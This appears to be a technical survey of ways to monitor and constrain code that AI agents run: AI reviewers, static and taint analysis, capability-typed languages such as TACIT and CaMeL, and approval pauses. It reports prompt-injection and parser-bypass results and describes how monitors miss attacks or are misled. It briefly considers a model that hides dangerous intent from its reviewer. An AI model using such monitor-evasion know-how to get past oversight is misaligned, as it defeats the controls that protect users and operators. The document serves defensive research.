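OpenAI's published rates look roughly similar to Anthropic's. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the sandbox requests that users had approved, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9% if the users were always right. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because people approve prompts so readily. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of real ones. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen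 secrets or external uploads, but 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that the additional misses were mostly cases the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

These results can't be used to rank the two products, because the companies used different test cases. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the comparison reflects the models more than their reviewers. Auto-review did make a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI had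 released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI reports that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review's reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

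### Getting the data before the review

Reviewers would judge a program better if they knew the values it will use. In *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, Lin and Milani Fard (2025) proposed a system that gets these values by running the agent's opening read-only steps. It stops at the first step that would change something and has a language model simulate the rest. A second model then judges the whole sequence, using real data from the steps that ran.

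This would not help much with the account program as written, because it mixes lookups and closures. If the 42 closures were spread randomly across the 200 accounts, the first would come after about five lookups on average (201/43 ≈ 4.7). The reviewer would then have five real records, probably including at most one of the blanks. The method suits programs that finish their lookups before making any changes.

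Lin and Milani Fard tested their evaluator on 162 existing cases using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models now, and found that a written description of the possible risks helped. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 73.5% when GPT-4 supplied the description. The version they tested couldn't yet use real data from the environment, so they didn't measure how much that data helps. They also assume that read-only steps are safe, though they acknowledge that such steps can leak passwords or other sensitive information.

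### One review or 242

Reviewing a program once instead of reviewing each of its calls changes how often false alarms occur, even if the monitor is equally accurate in both cases. Take a job the size of the account program in which all 242 calls are harmless, and a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 242 separate reviews is

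1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁴² ≈ 0.62, or 62%.

A single review of the whole program has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, so it interrupts work less often than reviewing each call separately. But a false alarm then blocks all 242 calls and stops the entire job. On average, both approaches wrongly block the same number of calls, about one per program (242 × 0.004 ≈ 0.97).

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the block. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and can try another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Mistakenly blocking one of 242 direct calls would usually be a minor nuisance. If the whole program were blocked by mistake, the agent would have to rewrite it or ask for help, though that might still take less work than reviewing 242 calls.

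The same reasoning applies to misses. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions. If it reviewed the 30 bad closures separately and its errors were independent, about five would get through. If it reviewed the program once, there would be a 17% chance that all 30 got through, which is also about five on average. Separate reviews would work better against an attack that needs several steps, since the monitor would only have to stop one of them. OpenAI's results include a benchmark that counts a run as caught if at least one of its actions is rejected, and Auto-review caught 96.1% of those runs.

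In practice the errors are correlated. The 200 lookups differ only in their account numbers, so a classifier that allows the first will probably allow the others. If it in effect makes one decision about lookups and another about closures, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.8%, not 62%. Anthropic says that repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks some piece of context, which would make it wrong every time. For network requests from its sandbox, Claude Code reuses a verdict on the same host and port for a while, so later requests repeat the first decision. The 62% is therefore more an illustration of how small error rates accumulate than a prediction for this job.

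The 0.4% may not apply to long programs either. It is an average over the mix of tool calls that Anthropic's employees made, and Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for short commands and long scripts. A long program has more lines that a cautious classifier might flag, which could raise the false-positive rate. It also surrounds a dangerous line with more harmless code and leaves more values unresolved, which could raise the miss rate.

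Reviewing the whole program should also make it easier to catch the attacks Dunkel describes, in which every call is permitted but the sequence is harmful. Auto mode's classifier may already get some of this benefit with direct calls, because it receives earlier tool calls along with the current one.

The obvious experiment would give the same monitor the same tasks, once as direct calls and once as programs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports having done this, and no such experiment appears to have been published. It would need to measure the harm the monitor missed and the jobs the agent finished, because a count of blocked actions would treat blocking a whole program the same as blocking a single account closure. It would also need tasks like the account job, where the code looks reasonable and the danger depends on the data.

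## Static analysis of the generated code

*Static analysis* applies fixed rules to a program's text to work out what the program could do, without running it. It gives the same result every time for the same program, often in under a millisecond, and a reassuring comment in the code can't change that result. A language model reviewing the account program, by contrast, might flag `or 0` one day and miss it the next. The main weakness of static analysis is that a program's text often doesn't determine what the program will do.

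### Code that agents deliver and code that they run

Much of the published evidence on static analysis and AI concerns uses other than monitoring, such as scanning code that an agent delivers as a product, like part of a website, for flaws that someone could exploit later. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares static analysis with working exploits on 28,984 pieces of model-written code. The analysis missed 40% of the pieces that the exploits broke. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) includes a benchmark on which analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs.

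Developers also scan the agent application itself, meaning the tools and settings around the model. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that found 40 of 42 known flaws in sample applications and raised six false alarms. The scanner processed 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds.

We can learn little from these results about the account program, which an agent writes and runs once to get a job done. The program can do harm without being attacked. Its call to `close_account` is legitimate but wrong for 30 of the customers, which isn't a security flaw. There is little research on checking this kind of code. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the mechanism they study. Only one fell under static analysis of agent-generated code, and it tests delivered code.

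### Matching text and listing calls

The simplest check searches the program's text for a list of patterns and reports any matches. A pattern for `close_account` would match the account program, but it would also match a comment that mentions the function. It would miss a program that assembled the name from two pieces of text. Rashidi describes a project called ShellSieve that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox to confirm they worked. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

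A parser turns the text into a *syntax tree*, which represents how the parts of the program fit together. A checker can use the tree to list every function call without mistaking comments or messages for code. For the account program, it would list `time.time`, `get_account`, `close_account` and `print`.

IBM's CUGA agent uses such a list to decide when to ask a person. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) explain that CUGA scans its code after writing it and pauses if it finds a call to a tool that needs approval. CUGA would pause the account program before the first lookup, which Docker's code mode would not do. The paper's main results measure how often the agent completes its tasks, so they don't show how many dangerous calls the scan catches.

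A list of calls doesn't show whether or how often each call will run. `close_account` appears once in the text but runs 42 times. The checker can also misread names. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 syntax-tree checks on Python that models wrote to control a system. In one run, a security check kept issuing warnings because it didn't recognize names defined inside nested helper functions.

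Shell scripts are harder to break into separate calls. OpenAI says that Codex splits a script into individual commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators, with no variables or wildcards. According to *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026), a guide on a personal blog, Codex treats anything more complicated as one command. Codex would therefore give a single verdict on a shell script that closed accounts in a loop.

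### Following the order of execution

*Control-flow analysis* takes the syntax tree and produces a graph showing which statements can run after which. In the account program's graph, every route to `close_account` passes through a lookup and a date comparison, and each loop iteration closes at most one account. Given a list of 200 accounts, the analyser can report that the program will close between 0 and 200 of them.

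The graph also lets a company check rules about order. It could require every route to `close_account` to pass a test that the login date exists. The account program would fail, because `or 0` replaces a missing date without testing for one. The agent could then add two lines after the lookup:

```python
    if account["last_login"] is None:
        continue
```

The new program would skip the 30 incomplete records. The harness could enforce the same rule on each nested call, but only once the program was running. *LACUNA* (2026), which has a compiler check an agent's code in advance, points out that stopping a script halfway can leave its environment in an inconsistent state. The static rule would reject the account program before it closed anything, if someone had already written the rule.

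Control-flow analysis treats both branches of an `if` as possible unless it can rule one out. Thirty independent `if` statements in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, so analysers usually merge paths where they rejoin. Merging discards the record of which branch was taken, so the analyser may warn about combinations of branches that can never happen.

### Following the data

*Taint analysis* follows data from a *source*, such as a customer record, to a *sink*, an operation where that data could do harm. Zhang and colleagues describe how their scanner does this in four steps:

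1. It marks the sources, such as a function's inputs and text returned by a model.
2. It builds a graph of how values pass from one variable to another.
3. It looks for code that makes a value safe, and lowers its confidence in a warning if it finds any.
4. It searches the graph for a route from a source to a sink, such as a function that runs text as code.

The output is a list of data routes that a reviewer can inspect. The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it cannot trace data that one function passes to another.

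Static analysis is a good way to catch programs in which every call is permitted but the sequence is harmful. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives the example of an agent that can read and send a user's email and might follow malicious instructions to send a summary of the inbox to an outsider. Meijer's rule forbids any data flow from the result of `fetch_email` to the body of a message addressed outside the company. The checker applies the rule to the agent's whole plan and rejects a plan that breaks it before any step runs. A similar rule could stop a program that reads customer records and posts them to a public page.

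The result of taint analysis on the account program depends on what counts as a flow. The account number passed to `close_account` comes straight from the company's list, and the result of `get_account` affects only whether the `if` statement allows the call. An analyser that tracks only copied values would therefore find no connection between `get_account` and `close_account`. One that also tracks conditions would find the connection, but it would also mark the printed total, because the count depends on the same comparison. In a longer program, tracking conditions can mark so much of the code that the warnings become hard to use.

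The analyser also needs descriptions of functions whose code it doesn't follow, and it can miss a leak if a description omits a flow. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, had a language model write 97 such descriptions for functions in six large codebases, then checked them with an algorithm, proving them complete for 93% of the functions covered. The code was ordinary Go software, but an agent's tools need descriptions too. The company would have to tell the analyser that `get_account` returns customer data and that `close_account` changes a record.

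### Soundness and false alarms

An analysis is *sound* if the set of behaviours it predicts contains every behaviour the program can have. "This program may close any of the listed accounts, and no others" is a sound prediction for the account program. "It closes only accounts whose last login was over a year ago" is unsound, because it leaves out the accounts with no date. If a sound analysis predicts nothing forbidden, the program can't do anything forbidden. But a sound analysis may also predict behaviour that never occurs, and so raise a false alarm. The prediction "This program might do anything" is always sound, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

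For general-purpose languages such as Python, false alarms are unavoidable in a sound checker that always gives an answer. Consider this program, where `calculate` does some arithmetic and changes nothing outside the program:

```python
calculate()
close_account("A-0093")
```

An agent could write a program that runs a calculation and then closes an account. The program closes the account only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether such a program closes the account could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

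*Rice's theorem*, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given behavior, unless all programs have that behavior or none do. A checker that always gives a verdict must therefore be wrong about some programs. If it is sound, meaning that it never approves a dangerous program, it must reject some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't establish how common these rejections are in practice, and it doesn't apply to languages restricted enough to make such questions answerable.

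The account program plainly stops after it has gone through the list, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle to analysing it. The analyser can determine that the program loops over all 200 accounts and that a lookup controls whether it calls `close_account` on each one. It can't determine that 42 accounts will close, because the login dates are in the database, or that 30 of those closures are wrong, because that also depends on what the user asked for.

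A written statement of the user's intention would help with the second problem, but it is easy to get wrong. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent's plan deletes every text file. The plan satisfies the requirement that the two files be gone afterwards, so Meijer adds a *frame condition*, which says that everything else must stay as it was. The account program would likewise satisfy a requirement to close every inactive account, even though it also closes accounts without a login date. If the statement required those accounts to stay open, a checker could find the error without seeing any records, because a missing date counts as zero, which is earlier than the cutoff. But someone would first have to decide what a missing date means, and the agent never asked.

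### What the text leaves out

Several ordinary features of programming put a program's behaviour beyond the reach of a checker that has only its text:

- With *dynamic evaluation*, a program builds new code as text while it runs and then executes it. The checker can find the instruction to execute, but may not be able to work out what the new code will be.
- Downloaded code isn't in the program at all. Even if the checker fetches a copy, the server may supply a different version when the program runs.
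- A *subprocess* is another program that the first one starts. A Python checker may treat the command that starts it as a piece of text, and the other program may be in a different language.
- Values read at run time, such as file names, web addresses and database records, can determine what an otherwise familiar call does.

A sound checker has to assume the worst in each case, so it rejects many harmless programs. A more permissive checker ignores what it can't resolve and gives up soundness. Designers can also ban the troublesome features. Dunkel's system lets organizations store short JavaScript programs as tools, and forbids dynamic evaluation, imports and direct network access in them. It enforces these bans with static analysis and a sandbox, but Dunkel doesn't claim to have proved the system secure.

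Such a ban would barely hinder the account program, which needs only two tools and a clock. It would hinder a coding agent much more, because that agent has to install packages and run a project's tests.

### Results for shell commands

Most of the measurements for code that agents run come from shell commands. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that examines each command before it runs. The checker undoes simple disguises, parses the command, and gives it four scores between 0 and 1, for what the command does, which files it touches, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. The first three scores each have a weight of 0.3, and the last has a weight of 0.1. The static version blocks a command if the weighted total reaches 0.15. One dangerous command scored 0.6 for what it does and zero on everything else, so its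 total was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, enough to block it.

They compared several checkers on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model | 67.3% | 11.2% | 46 ms |
| CARE, static only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, with a language model for doubtful cases | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

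Parsing contributed surprisingly little to detection, since the static version still caught 73.2% of the dangerous commands without its syntax-tree layer. It caught only 42.3% without its information about what commands do. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.8%, but the checker then blocked 23.1% of the harmless commands.

False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, the static version would block 76 of the 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000, along with about 180 harmless ones. Roughly 70% of its blocks would be mistakes.

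The checker also did worse on unfamiliar material. On a set of 69 ways to misuse ordinary programs, it caught about 59%, judging by the published scores, and blocked 15.9% of harmless commands. On 123 snippets from a public archive of exploits, it caught about 56%. The 22 text patterns caught about 70% of those snippets, because the snippets reuse stock phrases.

Most of these commands came from public collections, not from agents. In a separate test, a model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests. With no checker, 74.8% of them ran successfully in a sandbox, compared with 37.3% when static CARE screened them. Adding the language model raised the share to 52.5%, because it approved some commands that the static checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest it may have done so because the same model had written the commands.

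### When the checker and the shell disagree

A checker can also fail because it interprets a command differently from the shell that runs it. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, gave the same commands to the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents and to Bash in an isolated container, then recorded what each command did. In two of the agents, a parsing fault could hide a second command from the rules. All eight checkers allowed some commands that normally just inspect files but can also change files or start programs, depending on their arguments. Of 55 such cases, each checker allowed between 9 and 47.

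In Codex, approval could also remove the protection of the read-only sandbox. Tested alone, the sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases. But Codex ran a command outside the sandbox when it matched one of the user's allow-rules, which happened in 39 of the 55 cases. Li reported the newly found defects to the companies and maintainers in November 2026.

Li's alternative, ShellPlan, accepts only a limited part of Bash. It translates each command into a plan, checks the plan against a list of permitted programs and options, and then carries out that same plan without a shell, so no second interpretation can differ from the one it checked. An early prototype without the detailed lists of options still allowed 32 of the 55 cases, so a single interpretation wasn't enough by itself.

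The finished version allowed none of 4,174 attack cases. It held up 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands (7.5%) and typically took 0.035 ms to decide. The next strictest checkers, from Mistral and OpenAI, held up 17% and 23% of them. Other attacks might still work, because Li designed both the defence and most of the tests, and two rounds of auditing found security holes in earlier versions.

In recorded sessions from coding agents, ShellPlan accepted only 343 of 564 read-only steps. It rejected all 108 from OpenHands because that agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. In a separate test with ten harmless tasks per model, six leading models completed all 60 tasks without ShellPlan and 56 with it. Four smaller models completed 33 of 40 tasks without it but only 18 with it, often because they couldn't find another way to write a rejected command.

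The formal guarantee about what commands can change covers only about 20 programs whose options Li specified in detail. When the policy also allowed pytest, which runs a project's Python tests, 44 of 398 accepted commands had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs. ShellPlan checked the command that started the tests but not the Python code in them.

The same gap affects the account program. CARE doesn't read the contents of a script that a command runs, so its assessment of `python close_inactive.py` would be based on little more than the file's name. ShellPlan doesn't approve Python automatically and would refer the command to a person.

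## Languages that limit what a program can do

Features such as dynamic evaluation and subprocesses make programs hard to analyze statically, but many jobs don't need them. A company can have its agent write in a language without these features, whose compiler rejects any program that could take a forbidden action. The compiler only has to check that the program follows the language's rules, which is much easier than predicting what arbitrary code will do.

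### Capabilities

In Python, any line of a program can try to open a file or contact a server. Some languages make such effects depend on a *capability*, a value that code must hold to cause the effect. For example, if `accounts` is the capability for the account service, only a function that holds it can call `accounts.close("A-0093")`. A program can't create a capability itself. The harness has to supply it, and one part of the program can then pass it to another.

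The idea dates from 1966, and older capability languages enforce it only while a program runs. Odersky and colleagues enforce much of it before the program runs, using *types*, the labels for kinds of value (such as text or whole numbers) that compilers use to catch mismatches. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes in Scala 3 with an experimental feature called *capture checking*, which records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String ->{accounts} Int` takes text, returns a whole number and may use the `accounts` capability. A function of type `String -> Int` holds no capabilities, so it is *pure*, meaning that it can compute a result but can't change or send anything.

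Any agent that supports MCP can connect to TACIT and send it code, which runs only if it compiles. The compiler works in *safe mode*, which bans features that could hide a capability from it, such as forced type conversions and looking up code by name at run time. The program can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library, which grants three kinds of permission:

- `requestFileSystem` opens one folder and everything below it.
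- `requestNetwork` opens a list of named hosts.
- `requestExecPermission` allows a list of named commands.

Each permission lasts for one block of code. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from its block, and the compiler rejected the program because the handles would have allowed file access outside the block. The library still checks some things at run time, such as whether a computed path lies inside the permitted folder.

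### Using a secret without leaking it

Simply allowing or denying a program permission to read a file is often too crude. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server but could also send the key somewhere else. *Information-flow control* restricts where data may go after a program has read it. *SPA* (2026) describes two forms. Confidentiality rules keep sensitive data from unauthorized destinations, and integrity rules keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input.

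TACIT protects confidentiality with a wrapper, `Classified`. When a program reads a file from a folder that the operator has marked as secret, it receives the contents inside the wrapper. It can compute with them by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. The compiler accepts this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
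  val notes = readClassified("/data/secret/notes.txt")
  val size = notes.map(text => text.length)
  println(size)
}
```

The function inside `map` only counts characters, so it is pure. The last line prints a wrapped number. The agent receives `Classified(****)`, while the user receives the actual number through a separate channel.

An agent in the benchmark tried to print a GitHub key, with code much like this:

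```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val key = readClassified("/data/secret/github.txt")
  key.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` isn't pure. The compiler rejects the code before the program reads the file. The agent receives the error message and can try again.

The wrapper also stops a program from reading a private file and then sending its contents to a host the program is allowed to contact. An ordinary sandbox would allow both steps. If the task requires a language model to read the secret, TACIT can pass the wrapped text to a separate model that the operator trusts, and the answer comes back wrapped.

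### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 more in which the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran all 131 trials on two models, with and without the wrapper.

With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets to 8 of the 11 malicious users but in only 3 of the 120 injection trials. The wrapper didn't hinder ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, though the gap may be an artifact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn about an attack.

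None of the 131 trials produced a leak, but that result alone is compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%. The better reason for confidence is that the compiler applies the same rule to every program, whichever model wrote it.

Agents also seem able to write this kind of code. On τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to the typed results and the compiler's error messages. But they didn't test the same models with untyped code, so some of the gain may come from writing programs instead of making tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five issues.

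Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs in the τ²-bench runs had to be retried after a compiler error, usually only once. Compiling took less than a second. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each τ²-bench setting needed a few hundred more to describe its tools.

### Permissions from the surrounding program

In *LACUNA*, from the same group at EPFL, a developer writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves gaps for a model to fill. For each gap, the developer describes the task and specifies the type of result the code must produce. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there. The code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point, so the surrounding program sets the agent's permissions.

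For the account job, a developer could leave one gap where code can only do lookups and a later one where it can also close accounts. So a malicious instruction in a customer's record couldn't make the code in the first gap close an account.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have changed the balance before anyone noticed the mismatch.

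LACUNA's performance results are weaker than TACIT's. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point drop is substantial, though the paper describes the results as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on retail tasks and 89% of the code from a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on telecom tasks. The safety rules hold even if a model writes Scala badly, but the agent may never finish its task.

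### Tracking data as the program runs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, labels the data instead of checking the types of the code. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
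3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a second, *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in Python inspects the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities too, but they describe data, while a capability in TACIT grants the power to do something.

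Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't change the plan, because the privileged model never reads the posts. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. But the address would carry a tag showing that it came from the channel, and a rule could block the agent from sending anything to an address with that tag.

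CaMeL can use facts that exist only at run time, such as who may read a particular file. But a denied call can stop the program after earlier calls have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the whole plan before it starts. They convert the plan into a map of its possible steps and use a *model checker*, a program that searches every route through the map for one that breaks a rule. The privileged model receives any such route the checker finds and can repair the plan. The map lets loops repeat any number of times, so the check can block some safe plans.

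CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that a program can reveal a secret by what it doesn't do, and that a tracker that follows only the lines that ran can miss this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says Python's flexible types and error handling make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a language designed for security.

Garby and colleagues designed a small language and proved a form of *noninterference* for every program in it, including agents that write and run code. Roughly, noninterference means that changing secret data can't change what an outsider observes, except for whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

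AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the results of an agent's tools, allows a rough comparison of the three main systems. The table gives the share of user tasks completed and the number of successful attacks, out of about 950 for each system and model:

| System and model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
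| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| TACIT, o4-mini | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| LACUNA, o4-mini | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

All three stopped nearly every attack. TACIT's single failure is arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed far more of the workspace and Slack tasks than TACIT did, so TACIT's advantage in checking code early didn't make it more useful on those tasks. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

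### What strict rules cost

Newer models resist these particular attacks even without information-flow rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, in which agents write Haskell. They tested both systems on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the rules turned off.

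To test the rules themselves, Zhou and colleagues made the first step of each attack succeed. Whenever part of the agent read a planted instruction, they replaced that part's task with the attacker's. Without the rules, 16% to 42% of the attacks then achieved their goal, depending on the model. With the rules, none of the 735 attacks on each model did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

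CaMeL's task completion fell even further. Without any attack, it completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks with its rules off and only 4 to 6 with them on. ELBA completed 14 to 18 with its rules off and 8 to 10 with them on, but took about three times as long as CaMeL to run. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks in that paper's tests but completed only 31.0% of tasks.

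Part of the reason is *label creep*. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces afterwards may count as sensitive, and the rules start to block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this with thousands of invented tasks, without using language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Giving the sensitive tools to dedicated agents slowed the spread, as did letting agents communicate directly instead of through intermediaries. No arrangement stopped it, so they argue for *declassification*, a controlled way of removing a label.

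The account job would run into a similar problem if the company wrapped its customer records in `Classified`. The agent's program could work out whether each account was inactive, but the answer would stay inside the wrapper. The program couldn't close the account from within `map` either, because closing an account is an effect. So it couldn't close even the 12 inactive accounts unless the company added a tool that accepted the wrapped answer.

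### What the compiler doesn't check

TACIT doesn't cover external commands such as `python`, because the Scala compiler doesn't check the scripts they run. Odersky and colleagues, who list this as one of three gaps, recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

Timing is another gap, because a program could run longer when a secret has a certain property, and anyone who timed it would learn one bit about the secret. TACIT also doesn't check whether the program is correct, so an agent can do the wrong thing within its permissions.

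The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the library and the trusted model working as intended. The core of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own. *LACUNA* adds that its protection depends on how narrowly a developer grants permissions. An attacker may still persuade the model to misuse a capability that the task legitimately needs.

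### The account program with types

A typed language would catch the missing login dates, up to a point. The company could describe an account like this:

```scala
case class Account(id: String, lastLogin: Option[Long])
```

`Option[Long]` means that the login date is either a number or absent. The program can't compare it directly with the cutoff, because the compiler rejects a comparison between a number and something that might not be there. The agent has to decide what to do about a missing date, and both of these conditions compile:

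```scala
account.lastLogin.getOrElse(0L) < cutoff      // closes 42 accounts
account.lastLogin.exists(t => t < cutoff)     // closes 12 accounts
```

The first is the original `or 0` mistake in Scala. The model would get a compiler error before any account closed, and might then ask the user what to do about missing dates. But the error wouldn't show that 30 records lack a date, and the model might look for the quickest way to make it go away. In the τ²-bench runs, agents often mishandled values that might be missing, and one of the fixes suggested in the error message was to assert that the value was there.

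Capabilities wouldn't separate the good closures from the bad ones either, because permission to close accounts covers all 42.

Zhou and colleagues have a technique that would. In one of their tests, an agent compiles a bibliography and may include only entries from a trusted database. The function that writes an entry accepts only a special type of value, and only the function that fetches entries from the database can create one. Over 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The company could do the same with two functions:

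```scala
def checkInactive(id: String): Option[InactiveAccount]
def closeAccount(account: InactiveAccount): Unit
```

Only `checkInactive` can create an `InactiveAccount`, and only for an account with a login date on file that is more than a year old. The agent can write any program that uses these functions, but it can close only the 12 inactive accounts.

Writing `checkInactive` requires the company to decide in advance what a missing date means, as a rule in the harness would. But with the type, a program that skips the check never starts, so the agent can fix the program before it closes any accounts.

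## Pausing, limiting and undoing a running program

A company whose tools lack types like `InactiveAccount` can still stop the account program while it runs. When a mediated program calls `close_account`, the harness receives the account number before the account is closed, and the program waits for a result. The harness can apply a rule or ask a person, then carry out the call or return an error. The program continues after an error only if it has code to handle that error.

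### How long a program can wait

OpenAI's `require_approval` setting can pause a program that calls a tool on an MCP server until someone approves the call. Developers have to build the pause themselves for calls to the application's own functions.

The person approving a call may have only a few minutes to respond. In Anthropic's system, a call that gets no result within about four minutes raises a `TimeoutError` inside the program, and Claude "typically retries the call". The account program has no code for timeouts, so it would stop at that closure. If an employee approved the closure ten minutes later, the program would already have stopped. If the application closed the account anyway, and Claude had meanwhile restarted the program, the account service could receive the same closure request twice.

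An application could avoid the time limit by replying immediately that the closure is awaiting approval. But the account program ignores such replies, so it would report 42 closures before anyone had approved one.

When the code reaches a call that needs approval, Cloudflare's software saves the call and stops the program instead of keeping it waiting. After approval, it reruns the code from the beginning, supplying the recorded results of earlier calls, and carries out the approved call when it reaches it. A call can therefore wait for approval until an expiry time that the developer sets, according to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*. If all 42 closures needed approval, the program would start 43 times.

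This replay works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order. The account program might not, because it calculates its cutoff from the current time. For example, it might skip a customer who last logged in 364 days ago, then pause for two days before closing a later account. When it runs again, the skipped customer's last login is more than a year old, so the program tries to close that account at a point where the record has a different call. Cloudflare then ends the run with an error. The agent can prevent this by using the `codemode.step()` function to save the time from the first run.

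Rejecting a call also ends the run, but doesn't undo earlier closures. An employee who noticed a blank login date and rejected the closure would be right, but would also stop the rest of the job. If the program handled the 42 accounts in random order, it would make an average of about 0.39 proper closures (12/31) before the first bad one.

### Calls that happen twice

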